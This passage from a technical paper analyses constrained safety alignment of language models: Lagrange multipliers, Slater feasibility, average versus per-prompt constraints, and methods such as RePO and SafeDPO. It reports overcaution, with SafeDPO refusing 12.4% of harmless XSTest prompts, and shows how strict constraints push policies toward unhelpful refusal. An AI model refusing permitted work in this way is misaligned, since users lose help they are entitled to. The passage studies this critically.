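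A variance can't be negative, so the slope never falls as $\lambda$ rises. Only variation among responses to the same prompt counts. If all responses to each prompt were equally safe, no policy could change the average safety score, and $D$ would be a straight line.

If the slope of $D$ at $\lambda = 0$ is zero or more, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty meets the constraint, and the optimal multiplier is zero. Otherwise $D$ falls at first and reaches its minimum where the slope is zero. At that point the tilted policy meets the threshold exactly. A binary search can find this point because the slope never decreases as $\lambda$ grows.

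Whether the slope ever reaches zero depends on what happens for large $\lambda$. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y') + \lambda\,[s(x,y) - s(x,y')]}{\beta}\right).$$

If $y$ is less safe than $y'$, this ratio goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows, no matter how much more helpful $y$ is. In the limit only the safest responses to each prompt keep any probability, and the slope tends to

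$$M = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_y h(x,y)\big].$$

This is the best attainable average slack, which the direct test for strict feasibility also computes. The maximum ranges only over responses that the reference policy can give, because tilting can't raise the probability of a response that starts with zero probability. Latham and Moharrami assume that the reference policy can give every response, and note that otherwise their guarantees don't cover any response it can't give.

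To see why the sign of $M$ separates the three kinds of problem, let $g(x,y) \ge 0$ be the amount by which a response's safety score falls short of the best score for its prompt. Taking the best score out of each exponential gives

$$D(\lambda) = \lambda M + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \ln \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, g(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the second term falls to a finite limit, because the contributions from less safe responses vanish and those from the safest ones stay the same. The first term therefore determines how $D$ behaves at large $\lambda$. When $M$ is positive, $D$ eventually rises, so it has a minimum at a finite $\lambda$. When $M$ is zero, $D$ levels off at the limit of the second term, and it stays above that limit at every finite $\lambda$ unless the responses to each prompt are all equally safe. When $M$ is negative,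 $D$ falls without bound.

### The two-prompt example

Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose there are two equally likely prompts with two responses each. The reference policy gives each response half the time.

| Prompt | Response | Reward $r$ | Safety score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | comply | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | refuse | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | first response | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | second response | 0 | −0.5 |

The safest policy refuses prompt 1 and gives the second response to prompt 2. Its average safety score is $(1 - 0.5)/2 = 0.25$, so $M = 0.25 - b$.

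Write $p$ for the probability of complying with prompt 1 and $q$ for the probability of giving the first response to prompt 2. Under the tilted policy,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\lambda - 2}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda/2 - 1}}.$$

The average safety score is $0.25 - p - q/4$, and the mean reward is $p + q/2$. If the constraint binds, setting the average safety score equal to $b$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the optimal multiplier. At $b = 0$, for instance, $\lambda \approx 1.98$, $p \approx 0.124$ and $q \approx 0.503$. The last column of the table is the objective, which is the mean reward minus the KL penalty.

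| Threshold $b$ | Multiplier | Comply ($p$) | First response ($q$) | Mean reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.98 | 12.4% | 50.3% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 4.80 | 0.05% | 19.8% | 0.10 | −0.34 |
| 0.24 | 8.36 | below 0.001% | 4.0% | 0.02 | −0.59 |
| 0.249 | 13.0 | below 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.002 | −0.68 |
| 0.25 | none finite | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
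| 0.3 | none | no policy meets the threshold | | | |

At $b = -1$ the constraint has no effect, because training on reward alone already gives an average safety score of −0.81. Raising the threshold to 0 mostly changes the answer to prompt 1, where each unit of safety gained takes away less reward. Switching from complying to refusing on prompt 1 lowers reward by 2 and raises safety by 2, whereas switching responses on prompt 2 lowers reward by 1 and raises safety by only 0.5. By $b = 0.2$ the policy almost never complies with prompt 1, and any further safety has to come from prompt 2.

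The dual function in this example is

$$D(\lambda) = (0.25 - b)\lambda - \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{2 - 2\lambda}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{1 - \lambda/2}\big).$$

For large $\lambda$ the last two terms vanish. With $b = 0$, the remaining expression rises by 0.25 for each unit of $\lambda$. With $b = 0.25$, the function decreases towards $-\ln 2 \approx -0.69$ without reaching it. With $b = 0.3$, it eventually falls by 0.05 per unit, and is about −1.18 at $\lambda = 10$ and −5.69 at $\lambda = 100$.

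### What the optimum means close to the border

When $b$ is close to the borderline value, the policies that meet the constraint are nearly identical, so optimizing the reward can change the policy only slightly. With $b = 0.249$, a policy must have $p + q/4 \le 0.001$, so it can comply with prompt 1 at most 0.1% of the time and give the first response to prompt 2 at most 0.4% of the time.

Suppose the reward for the first response to prompt 2 doubles from 1 to 2. At $b = 0$, the optimal policy's probability of giving that response rises from 50% to 70%, and its probability of complying with prompt 1 falls from 12% to 7% to compensate. At $b = 0.249$, the same change raises the multiplier from 13.0 to 15.0 but leaves the policy unchanged to within rounding.

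The multiplier can be read as an exchange rate between safety and reward. At $b = 0$, a response whose safety score is 0.1 lower needs about 0.2 more reward to get the same tilt. At $b = 0.249$, it needs 1.3 more, in an example where rewards only range from 0 to 2.

Small differences in the safety score can therefore determine the answer. Suppose prompt 1 has two possible refusals, a bare one with reward 0 and one with reward 1 that points the user to a safer source of help, and the reference policy gives them equally often. If their safety scores are equal, the more useful refusal is $e$ times as likely as the bare one at every $\lambda$, and makes up 73% of refusals. Now suppose the learned score puts the bare refusal 0.01 higher, a difference that could easily be noise. The more useful refusal still makes up 70% of refusals at $\lambda = 13$, but the two are equally likely at $\lambda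 = 100$, and at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the policy almost never gives the more useful one.

The multiplier becomes a poor guide to the policy as the threshold approaches 0.25. Lowering the threshold from 0.249 to 0.248 reduces the multiplier from 13.0 to 11.6, and raising it to 0.25 makes the multiplier infinite. Yet the probability of the first response to prompt 2 stays between zero and 0.8% across all three thresholds. In general, the optimal multiplier changes at a rate of $1/D''$ per unit of threshold, and $D''$ at the optimum is about 0.25 for $b = 0$ but only 0.0005 for $b = 0.249$.

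At the borderline threshold, the constrained problem still has an optimum, which is to always refuse prompt 1 and always give the second response to prompt 2. No finite multiplier produces this policy exactly, but with a moderately large one, $\lambda = 20$, the tilted policy misses the threshold by only about 0.00003. The failure of strict feasibility therefore makes little practical difference here to someone who only wants a decent model.

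### Past the border

At $b = 0.3$ no policy satisfies the constraint, so there is no constrained optimum. The tilted policies still exist for every $\lambda$, and a method that keeps raising $\lambda$ while the constraint is violated will move through them toward the policy of highest average safety, which scores 0.25 and falls short by 0.05. The threshold doesn't affect this path, so a threshold of 3 leads to the same policy as a threshold of 0.3.

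The limit is sensible in one respect, since it comes as near to the threshold as any policy can, but it is also the least helpful policy in the example. By setting the threshold slightly higher than any policy can reach, the developer gets the same policy as someone who doesn't care about helpfulness at all. With a threshold of 0.2, the developer would have given up 0.05 of average safety and kept a mean reward of 0.10. With a threshold of 0, the mean reward would have been 0.38.

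The reward still matters when several responses to a prompt tie for the highest safety score, because the limit divides the probability among them in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which favours the more helpful ones. Exact ties will be rare with real-valued learned scores, so this may not help much unless the developer rounds the scores or treats all sufficiently safe responses as equal. With several constraints there may be no single safest policy, and the outcome then depends on how the method trades one shortfall against another.

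The tilted policy's shortfall helps distinguish a borderline problem from an infeasible one, which a large multiplier alone can't do. As $\lambda$ rises from 10 to 20, the shortfall falls from 0.0045 to practically zero for $b = 0.25$, but only from 0.0545 to 0.05 for $b = 0.3$. Computing $M$ directly is simpler, since it needs only the safety scores.

### How fast the multiplier grows

In the table, shrinking the margin tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, raises the multiplier from 8.36 to 13.0. This is slow growth. Once the policy has all but stopped complying with prompt 1, a margin of $\xi = 0.25 - b$ requires $q = 4\xi$, and solving for the multiplier gives

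$$\lambda^\star \approx 2 + 2 \ln\frac{1 - 4\xi}{4\xi}.$$

Each further tenfold cut in the margin adds about $2\ln 10 \approx 4.6$ to $\lambda$. $\lambda$ grows only logarithmically because the probability of the less safe response falls exponentially in $\lambda$.

The general bound on the multiplier is looser. If the Slater policy is the safest policy, which has an objective of −0.69, the bound at $b = 0$ is $(0.22 + 0.69)/0.25 \approx 3.6$, while the true value is 1.98. At $b = 0.249$ the bound is 15.0, fairly close to the true value of 13.0. Both bounds use the optimal value, which is not known in advance. Replacing it with $D(0) \approx 1.03$, the best value without the constraint, gives bounds of 6.9 at $b = 0$ and about 1,720 at $b = 0.249$. These can be computed in advance, but a developer who relied on them would think the problem far harder than it is.

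Logarithmic growth depends on a clear gap between the safest response and the next safest. For prompt 2 this gap is 0.5, and the factor of 2 in front of the logarithm is $\beta$ divided by the gap. If the first response to prompt 2 had a safety score of −0.55 instead of −1, the gap would be 0.05, and the multiplier at a margin of 0.001 would be about 84.

*An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (2018) finds the same dependence in more general linear programmes with an added entropy term. Their solutions converge to the true optimum as the term's weight shrinks. Convergence is slow until the inverse of the weight exceeds a level inversely proportional to the gap between the best and next-best values, and exponentially fast afterwards. The paper also gives a family of examples in which this behaviour can't be improved by more than a constant factor. When rewards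 are equal and the reference policy is uniform, the tilted policy solves such a programme, with $\lambda/\beta$ as the inverse weight.

A language model can give very many responses, and many of them probably have scores close to the best, so the fast regime may begin only at very large multipliers. The opposite extreme from the two-prompt example has one prompt, equal rewards for all responses, and reference-policy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. For large $\lambda$, the tilted policy's average score is about $1 - \beta/\lambda$. A threshold that leaves a margin of $\xi$ then needs $\lambda^\star \approx \beta/\xi$, which is 1,000 when $\beta = 1$ and the margin is 0.001. Here the multiplier grows as fast as the general bound allows, so the slow growth in the table probably reflects the small size of the examples.

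### The same pattern in a language model

With a real model, nobody can sum over all responses, so the slope must be estimated from samples. Huang and colleagues draw a batch of responses to each prompt from the reference policy and score each response once. For any $\lambda$, they weight the sampled responses in proportion to $e^{(r + \lambda s)/\beta}$, take the weighted average of the safety scores for each prompt, average over prompts, and subtract the threshold. The same scored batch works for every multiplier and threshold, so checking many thresholds before training takes little extra computation.

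*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports a sweep of this kind for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Its method leaves the model's weights alone. It estimates a multiplier from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, and at run time it draws 20 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward minus weighted cost. The constraint caps the average cost, so a lower cap is stricter. The sweep included these caps:

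| Cap on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | |

The sequence resembles the worked example. The multiplier is zero while the constraint is not binding, rises gradually as the cap tightens, and then jumps. Moving the cap from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies the multiplier by ten but lowers the average cost by only 0.14. The sweep is too coarse to show whether the growth is logarithmic or faster. In several rows, the average cost is about 0.13 below the cap, where the theory predicts equality. One likely reason is that the method is conservative by design. It re-estimates the multiplier on resampled prompts and uses a value near the top of the resulting range.

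The paper describes the cap of −5 in the last row as infeasible for the base model, but the calculation uses only 20 responses per prompt, which may be too few to establish this. However large the multiplier, the sampled slope can't exceed the average slack of the safest response in each sample. The safest of 20 responses will usually be less safe than the safest of 2,000, so a small sample makes a feasible problem look closer to borderline than it is, and can even make it look infeasible. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that their estimated multipliers were too large when they drew fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, particularly for demanding thresholds.

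The available guarantee on the estimated multiplier is also weakest when the problem is nearly borderline. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* searches only up to a chosen cap on $\lambda$, because without one there may be no finite minimiser. It proves that, with high probability, the error in the multiplier is at most the error in the estimated slope divided by the smallest value of $D''$ over the search range. Near the border, the search range has to be long, and $D''$ becomes tiny towards its far end. The bound on the slope error also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the cap. With the scores in the two-prompt example and a cap just above 13, this constant exceeds $10^{13}$, and quadrupling the number of sampled responses only halves the bound. Actual errors are surely far smaller than this worst-case bound, but it gives no useful assurance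 about a multiplier of that size.

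## From one average constraint to a constraint on every prompt

In the two-prompt example with a threshold of 0, the best policy meets the average constraint even though neither possible answer to prompt 2 has a safety score above −0.5. Its answers average about 0.75 on prompt 1 and about −0.75 on prompt 2, so frequent refusals of prompt 1 offset the low scores on prompt 2. A developer who objects to this can apply the threshold to each prompt separately or to every possible response. Applying it to each prompt makes strict feasibility harder to obtain, and applying it to every response rules strict feasibility out.

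### Three kinds of constraint

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[h(x,y)] \ge 0$ |
| Per-prompt | $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[h(x,y)] \ge 0$ for every prompt $x$ |
| Per-response | $h(x,y) \ge 0$ for every $x$ and every $y$ with $\pi(y \mid x) > 0$ |

Each constraint in the table implies the ones above it, because an average of numbers that are all zero or more is itself zero or more, but the reverse does not hold. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, where the model's answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, which passes a limit of zero even though half of the answers are unsafe, a problem the paper calls "safety compensation".

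A per-prompt constraint prevents low costs on one prompt from offsetting high costs on another, but different responses to the same prompt can still offset each other. If one response to a prompt has a cost of −10 and another, unsafe response has a cost of 5, a policy can give the unsafe response two thirds of the time and still have an average cost of zero.

Offsetting is hard to defend because of how these costs are scaled. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that the cost model of Dai and colleagues must rank even pairs of harmless responses, giving one a higher cost than the other. How far a cost lies below zero therefore partly reflects comparisons among harmless answers, yet an average constraint lets this distance offset actual harm. If a harmless answer's cost drops from −5 to −10, the cost of another, equally likely answer can rise by 5 without changing the average, although the drop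 may not make any user safer.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which falls between constraining the average and constraining every prompt. For every cost level, the trained policy must be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed it, a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. A policy then can't offset additional very harmful answers by lowering the cost of harmless ones. The reference policy meets this requirement, so the problem is always feasible, but the requirement is weak if the reference policy is unsafe. If the distribution pools all prompts, a policy can also offset becoming less safe on some prompts by becoming safer on others.

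Most methods constrain the average, which is easier to train against and needs only one multiplier. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead fits a separate multiplier to each training example.

### Training against the constraint on every response

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces the cost $c$ with the rectified cost $c^+ = \max(c, 0)$. A safe response then counts as zero however low its cost is, so it can't offset an unsafe one.

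At each training step, the model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. For safe answers, the update uses only the reward. For unsafe answers, it uses the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, with the result divided by $1 + \lambda$ to keep the two groups on the same scale. The method then adds a multiple of the batch's average rectified cost to $\lambda$, up to a preset maximum. Since that average is never negative, $\lambda$ never falls. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, $\lambda$ falls whenever the plain average cost is below the limit, which weakens the penalty on the remaining unsafe answers.

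Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B on prompts from Dai and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using the same group's published reward and cost models. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues. The table gives the average cost on the test prompts, the share of answers with a cost of zero or less, the change in average reward from the starting model, and the share of answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

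| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Cost ≤ 0 | Change in reward | Safe per GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | −0.19 | 59.50% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.59% | | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 | 45.91% |
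| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | +2.90 | 24.95% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO reach similar average costs, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers are unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's. A policy can evidently have an average cost 12.5 below the limit and still give a fair number of unsafe answers. SACPO on Llama3.2-3B ends with a positive average cost, so it fails even the average constraint, and its unsafe answers can't be explained by safe answers offsetting them in the average.

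Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, which seems too strong. For Alpaca-7B, other groups trained and released both baselines. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained Safe RLHF themselves, but with a policy learning rate of $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$, against $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for RePO. The same cost model guided training and scored the test answers. GPT-4o provides a more independent check, and it ranks RePO first on both models, though with far lower safety rates. In comparisons with the original Alpaca-7B, it preferred RePO's answers 67.6% of the time and the original's 8.0% of the time. But its instructions put harmlessness first, so this is weak evidence about helpfulness.

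A second experiment tests offsetting more directly. Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above zero, close to zero and below zero, and ran each method five times with different random seeds. In the set that started below zero, nearly half of the answers were unsafe even though the average constraint already held. Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on this set. In the last steps of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, but only a few were with RePO. These counts come from training batches, but they are what we would expect if training stops pushing for safer answers once the average constraint holds.

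*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces the per-response constraint through the training data instead. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on ranked pairs of responses without a separate reward model. If the preferred response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps the ranking, and if both are unsafe, it discards the pair. Kim and colleagues tested the method on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound harmful. SafeDPO gave harmless answers to all of the harmful prompts, against 84.5% for Safe RLHF, but it also wholly or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, against 3.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict constraint. When human annotators labelled answers to 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, they found almost no difference in safety between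 the two methods (0.943 and 0.932), so the size of the advantage seems to depend on the prompts and the judge.

### The worst prompt sets the margin

If a policy can be any assignment of probabilities, its behaviour on one prompt places no limit on its behaviour on another. The per-prompt problem then splits into a separate problem for each prompt. A prompt's average slack can be as high as the slack of its safest response, $\max_y h(x,y)$, and no higher. The whole problem is therefore feasible only if every prompt has an acceptable response, and the largest Slater margin that any policy can have is

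$$\min_x \max_y h(x,y).$$

A single average constraint depends on the mean over prompts instead, which is never smaller than the minimum. In the running example with a threshold of 0, that mean is 0.25, but the per-prompt problem is infeasible because the safest response to prompt 2 has a slack of −0.5. The per-prompt problem is strictly feasible only if the threshold is below −0.5.

With many prompts, a few difficult ones are enough to make the problem infeasible. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 has no acceptable response, and that this happens independently from prompt to prompt. The probability that all 12,000 prompts in a training set can meet the constraint is then

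$$0.999^{12{,}000} \approx 6 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about six in a million. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about one prompt in 17,300. Real prompts are not independent. If difficult prompts come in clusters of near-duplicates, a set of the same size is more likely to contain none of them. The expected number of difficult prompts is still 12, though. Under an average constraint these 12 would hardly matter. If their best slack were −5 and everyone else's were 1, the average margin would be 0.994.

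Some training methods remove data from prompts for which they find no safe response. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) samples several responses to each prompt and drops the prompt if none of them is safe, and SafeDPO discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. This keeps training workable, but the model learns nothing about safety from the prompts that determine whether the per-prompt problem is feasible. Some of the dropped prompts may have a safe response that the sample missed.

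The per-prompt Lagrangian has a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each prompt, with the weighted slack $\lambda(x)\,h(x,y)$ averaged over prompts and responses. At a threshold of −0.75, where both versions of the running example are strictly feasible, they lead to different policies:

| Constraint | Multipliers | Comply with prompt 1 | First response to prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.23 for both prompts | 82% | 71% |
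| Per-prompt | 0.03 and 2 | 87.5% | 50% |

The average constraint gets most of its safety from prompt 1, where safety reduces reward less. The per-prompt constraint barely changes the policy on prompt 1 and puts most of its weight on prompt 2. A per-prompt constraint can therefore make a policy less safe on an easy prompt than an average constraint would, because the easy prompt no longer has to compensate for a hard one. At a threshold of 0, a constraint on prompt 1 alone would allow the policy to comply half the time, compared with 12% under the average constraint.

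A prompt with no acceptable response has no finite optimal multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning with a learned multiplier for each state. If no policy can make a state safe, the updates drive that state's multiplier to infinity. With unrestricted policies, other prompts are unaffected, so the multiplier for prompt 2 can grow forever while the multiplier for prompt 1 settles at 1. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a very large multiplier on one prompt may well change its answers to others.

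### When the number of prompts is infinite

A training set is finite, so if every prompt in it has a positive margin, the smallest margin is also positive. But users can send an unlimited variety of prompts, and theoretical models often allow infinitely many. With infinitely many prompts, the margins can all be positive but come arbitrarily close to zero, so no single $\xi > 0$ works for every prompt.

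To see what happens to the multipliers, suppose prompt $k$ has a safe response with reward 0 and slack $1/k$, and an unsafe response with reward 1 and slack −1. The reference policy gives each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. Solving each prompt separately gives

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1 + \ln k}{1 + 1/k}.$$

This is about 7.9 for $k = 1{,}000$ and 14.8 for $k = 1{,}000{,}000$. Each prompt has a finite optimal multiplier, but no single finite bound holds for all prompts.

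This matters only if the difficult prompts occur often enough. If the probability of prompt $k$ falls like $2^{-k}$, the average multiplier is finite. If it falls only like $1/(k (\ln k)^2)$, the average is infinite. In duality theories that require multipliers to have a finite average, there is then no optimal multiplier, even though each prompt has one of its own.

A uniform positive margin rules out this kind of growth, but it doesn't guarantee an optimal set of ordinary multipliers when one quantity affects all the constraints. Take a single number $t$, such as a model's overall readiness to comply, and maximise it subject to $t \le 1 + 1/k$ for every $k$. Choosing $t = 0$ leaves a slack of at least 1 everywhere. The best value is $t = 1$, where every individual constraint still has slack, so no single constraint is responsible for the limit. With multipliers $\lambda_k$ that sum to 1,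 the dual value is

$$1 + \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{k},$$

and if they sum to anything else it is infinite. Moving the weight to later and later constraints brings the value as close to 1 as one likes, but no choice of multipliers reaches it.

The missing weight belongs to the limiting constraint $t \le 1$, which is not on the original list. *Strong duality in infinite convex optimization* (2025) deals with this by using an ordinary sequence of multipliers with a finite sum, plus one extra multiplier for a limiting constraint. An appendix to the economics paper *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (2025) gives the more abstract version, in which a multiplier for infinitely many constraints splits into a sequence with a finite sum and a "purely finitely additive" part, which gives no weight to any individual constraint. A method that stores one number per prompt can't represent that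 second part.

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) studies learning with a constraint at every data point. It assumes that optimal multipliers exist and notes that conditions such as Slater's are the usual way to guarantee this. Although training imposes the constraint at every data point, the paper's result for new data is only that, with high probability, the learned model meets the requirement on all but a small share of inputs.

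### Why rectified cost leaves no room to spare

Rectification turns the per-response constraint into a single average. Because $c^+$ is never negative, its average can be zero only if every response the policy can give has a rectified cost of zero. The requirement that every possible response be safe is therefore equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^+] \le 0.$$

The slack of this constraint is $-\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^+]$, so a strictly feasible policy would need a negative average rectified cost. Rectified costs are never negative, so no strictly feasible policy exists. Even a policy whose responses all have a cost of −10 has a slack of zero, the same as if they all had a cost of zero.

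Rewriting the requirement as a different continuous constraint doesn't make it strictly feasible. If a policy satisfied such a constraint strictly, policies close enough to it would satisfy the constraint too. Some of those would occasionally give an unsafe response, which the requirement forbids.

The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues assumes Slater's condition, which strict constraints need not satisfy. Peng and colleagues therefore consider strong duality "very likely to fail" and describe $\lambda$ as a growing penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier. However, for a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, the earlier compactness argument still shows that the gap is zero. The problem is instead that there is normally no finite optimal multiplier.

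They also prove that the constrained problem is equivalent to choosing the best policy under a penalty $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^+]$, with $\lambda$ set to its worst value for each policy. Taking the worst $\lambda$ before choosing the policy recovers the original problem for any Lagrangian, even without strict feasibility. But RePO updates the policy against the current, finite $\lambda$, so the theorem doesn't show that training reaches the constrained optimum.

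Prompt 1 of the running example, taken alone, shows how close a finite $\lambda$ can come. The rectified cost is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, so only a policy that always refuses satisfies the constraint, and the best constrained value is $-\ln 2$. The dual function has the same form as in the earlier borderline example with two responses:

$$D(\lambda) = \ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{2-\lambda} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = -\ln 2 + \ln\!\left(1 + e^{2-\lambda}\right).$$

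Again it approaches the best constrained value as $\lambda$ grows but does not reach that value at any finite $\lambda$. Without rectification, the same prompt with the same limit of zero would have an optimal multiplier of 1, and the policy would comply half the time.

The tilted policy complies with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda - 2}}.$$

Cutting compliance to 0.1% requires $\lambda = 2 + \ln 999 \approx 8.9$. Cutting it to one in a million requires about 15.8, and every further factor of ten adds about 2.3. In this example, a moderate $\lambda$ is therefore enough for nearly perfect safety, but no finite $\lambda$ brings compliance to zero.

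Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for many prompts and responses. They subtract a fixed charge $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response, however severe, and assume that the reference policy gives safe responses with probability at least $\delta$ on every prompt. The best policy then gives unsafe responses with probability at most $\epsilon$ on every prompt if

$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

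With a reward range of 2, $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 1/2$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is also 8.9, so it is exact for prompt 1. $\delta$ has to hold for every prompt, so the worst one matters here too. If the reference policy gives a safe response to some prompt only once in a million times, the middle term adds 13.8 to the bound. The unsafe probability approaches zero only as the penalty goes to infinity.

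### Finite logits and a small allowance

A language model has the same limitation even without multipliers. Before each token, its last layer assigns a number called a logit, $z_v$, to every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$\Pr(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a complete response is the product of finitely many token probabilities, so it is positive too. The model can therefore produce every possible response up to its maximum length, including the unsafe ones. Training can make unsafe responses extremely unlikely, but no finite weights can make them impossible. For example, a token whose logit is 20 below another's is still possible, though about 500 million times less likely than the other token.

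Software outside the model can produce exact zeros by blocking tokens or rejecting whole responses, but it has to recognise every unsafe response. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) leave the model's weights unchanged and try to steer its output toward safe responses with probability approaching one. They use non-negative costs, so that later tokens can't cancel harm done by earlier ones, and track how much of a safety budget remains as the response grows. Exhausting the budget brings an infinite penalty in their theory, but in practice they use a large finite one and search among possible continuations. Their safety rate was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already undergone safety training. Even a perfect score on a finite test doesn't show that the probability of an unsafe response is zero.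 For example, if we treat the 200 harmful XSTest prompts that SafeDPO answered safely as independent trials, the result is still consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 1.5%.

A small positive allowance avoids the problem:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^+] \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon > 0.$$

If every prompt has a safe response, a policy that gives only safe responses now has a slack of $\epsilon$. The problem is therefore strictly feasible, and with the KL penalty its optimal multiplier is finite as long as the reference policy can give those responses. A softmax model can also be strictly feasible, because it only has to make unsafe responses rare enough. On prompt 1, the optimal multiplier is 8.9 with an allowance of 0.001, and the general bound based on the Slater margin is 9.9. With an allowance of 0.1, the optimal multiplier falls to 4.2.

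The allowance limits frequency and severity together. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a policy can give a response with a cost of 1 once in 1,000 times, or one with a cost of 10 once in 10,000 times. Rectification stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, but a policy can still use the whole allowance on a few prompts. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, it could always give a response with a cost of 1 to the same prompt and answer the others safely. A separate allowance for each prompt would prevent this.

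When some prompts have no safe response, the allowance has to cover the harm that no policy can avoid. Strict feasibility then requires

$$\epsilon > \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_y c^+(x,y)\big].$$

If one prompt in 1,000 has no response with a cost below 1, and every other prompt has a safe response, any average allowance above 0.001 is enough. In the running example, the least harmful response to prompt 2 has a cost of 0.5, so an average allowance must exceed 0.25, and an allowance applied to each prompt separately must exceed 0.5.

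## Whether a strictly safe policy exists

Papers on constrained alignment usually justify strict feasibility in a sentence or two, most often by pointing out that a model can always refuse. This is a good argument when the constraints only limit harm, but it doesn't work when the developer also limits refusals or requires the model to help.

### The reasons papers give

Huang and colleagues assume strict feasibility "so that the constraints are of practical interest". This is a reason to want the assumption to hold, but it isn't evidence that it does. A ban on every unsafe response is also of practical interest, yet it is never strictly feasible. Li and colleagues say only that the condition is standard in this kind of analysis.

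Huang and colleagues measure safety relative to the reference policy, so for some values of the required improvements $b$, a strictly safe policy clearly exists. If $b$ is negative in every constraint, the reference policy is a Slater policy. If there is one constraint and $b$ is zero, the reference policy has no slack, but moving a little probability towards the safer of two responses to some prompt creates slack. Strict feasibility needs checking only if $b$ is positive in some constraint, or if there are several constraints and $b$ is zero in at least one.

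In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) appeal to "prior knowledge" of strictly feasible solutions but don't say what that knowledge is. Their experiment is better evidence. They scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, with a limit of zero on the average cost. A model with only supervised fine-tuning averaged 10.63, while Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, averaged −11.64. If the spread they report for Beaver-v1 (10.14) is a standard deviation, the standard error of its average is at most about 0.23, so chance can't explain an average this far below the limit. By the cost model's scores, then, a strictly feasible policy exists for a single average constraint on prompts like these. The experiment doesn't show that one exists for several constraints or for a constraint on every prompt.

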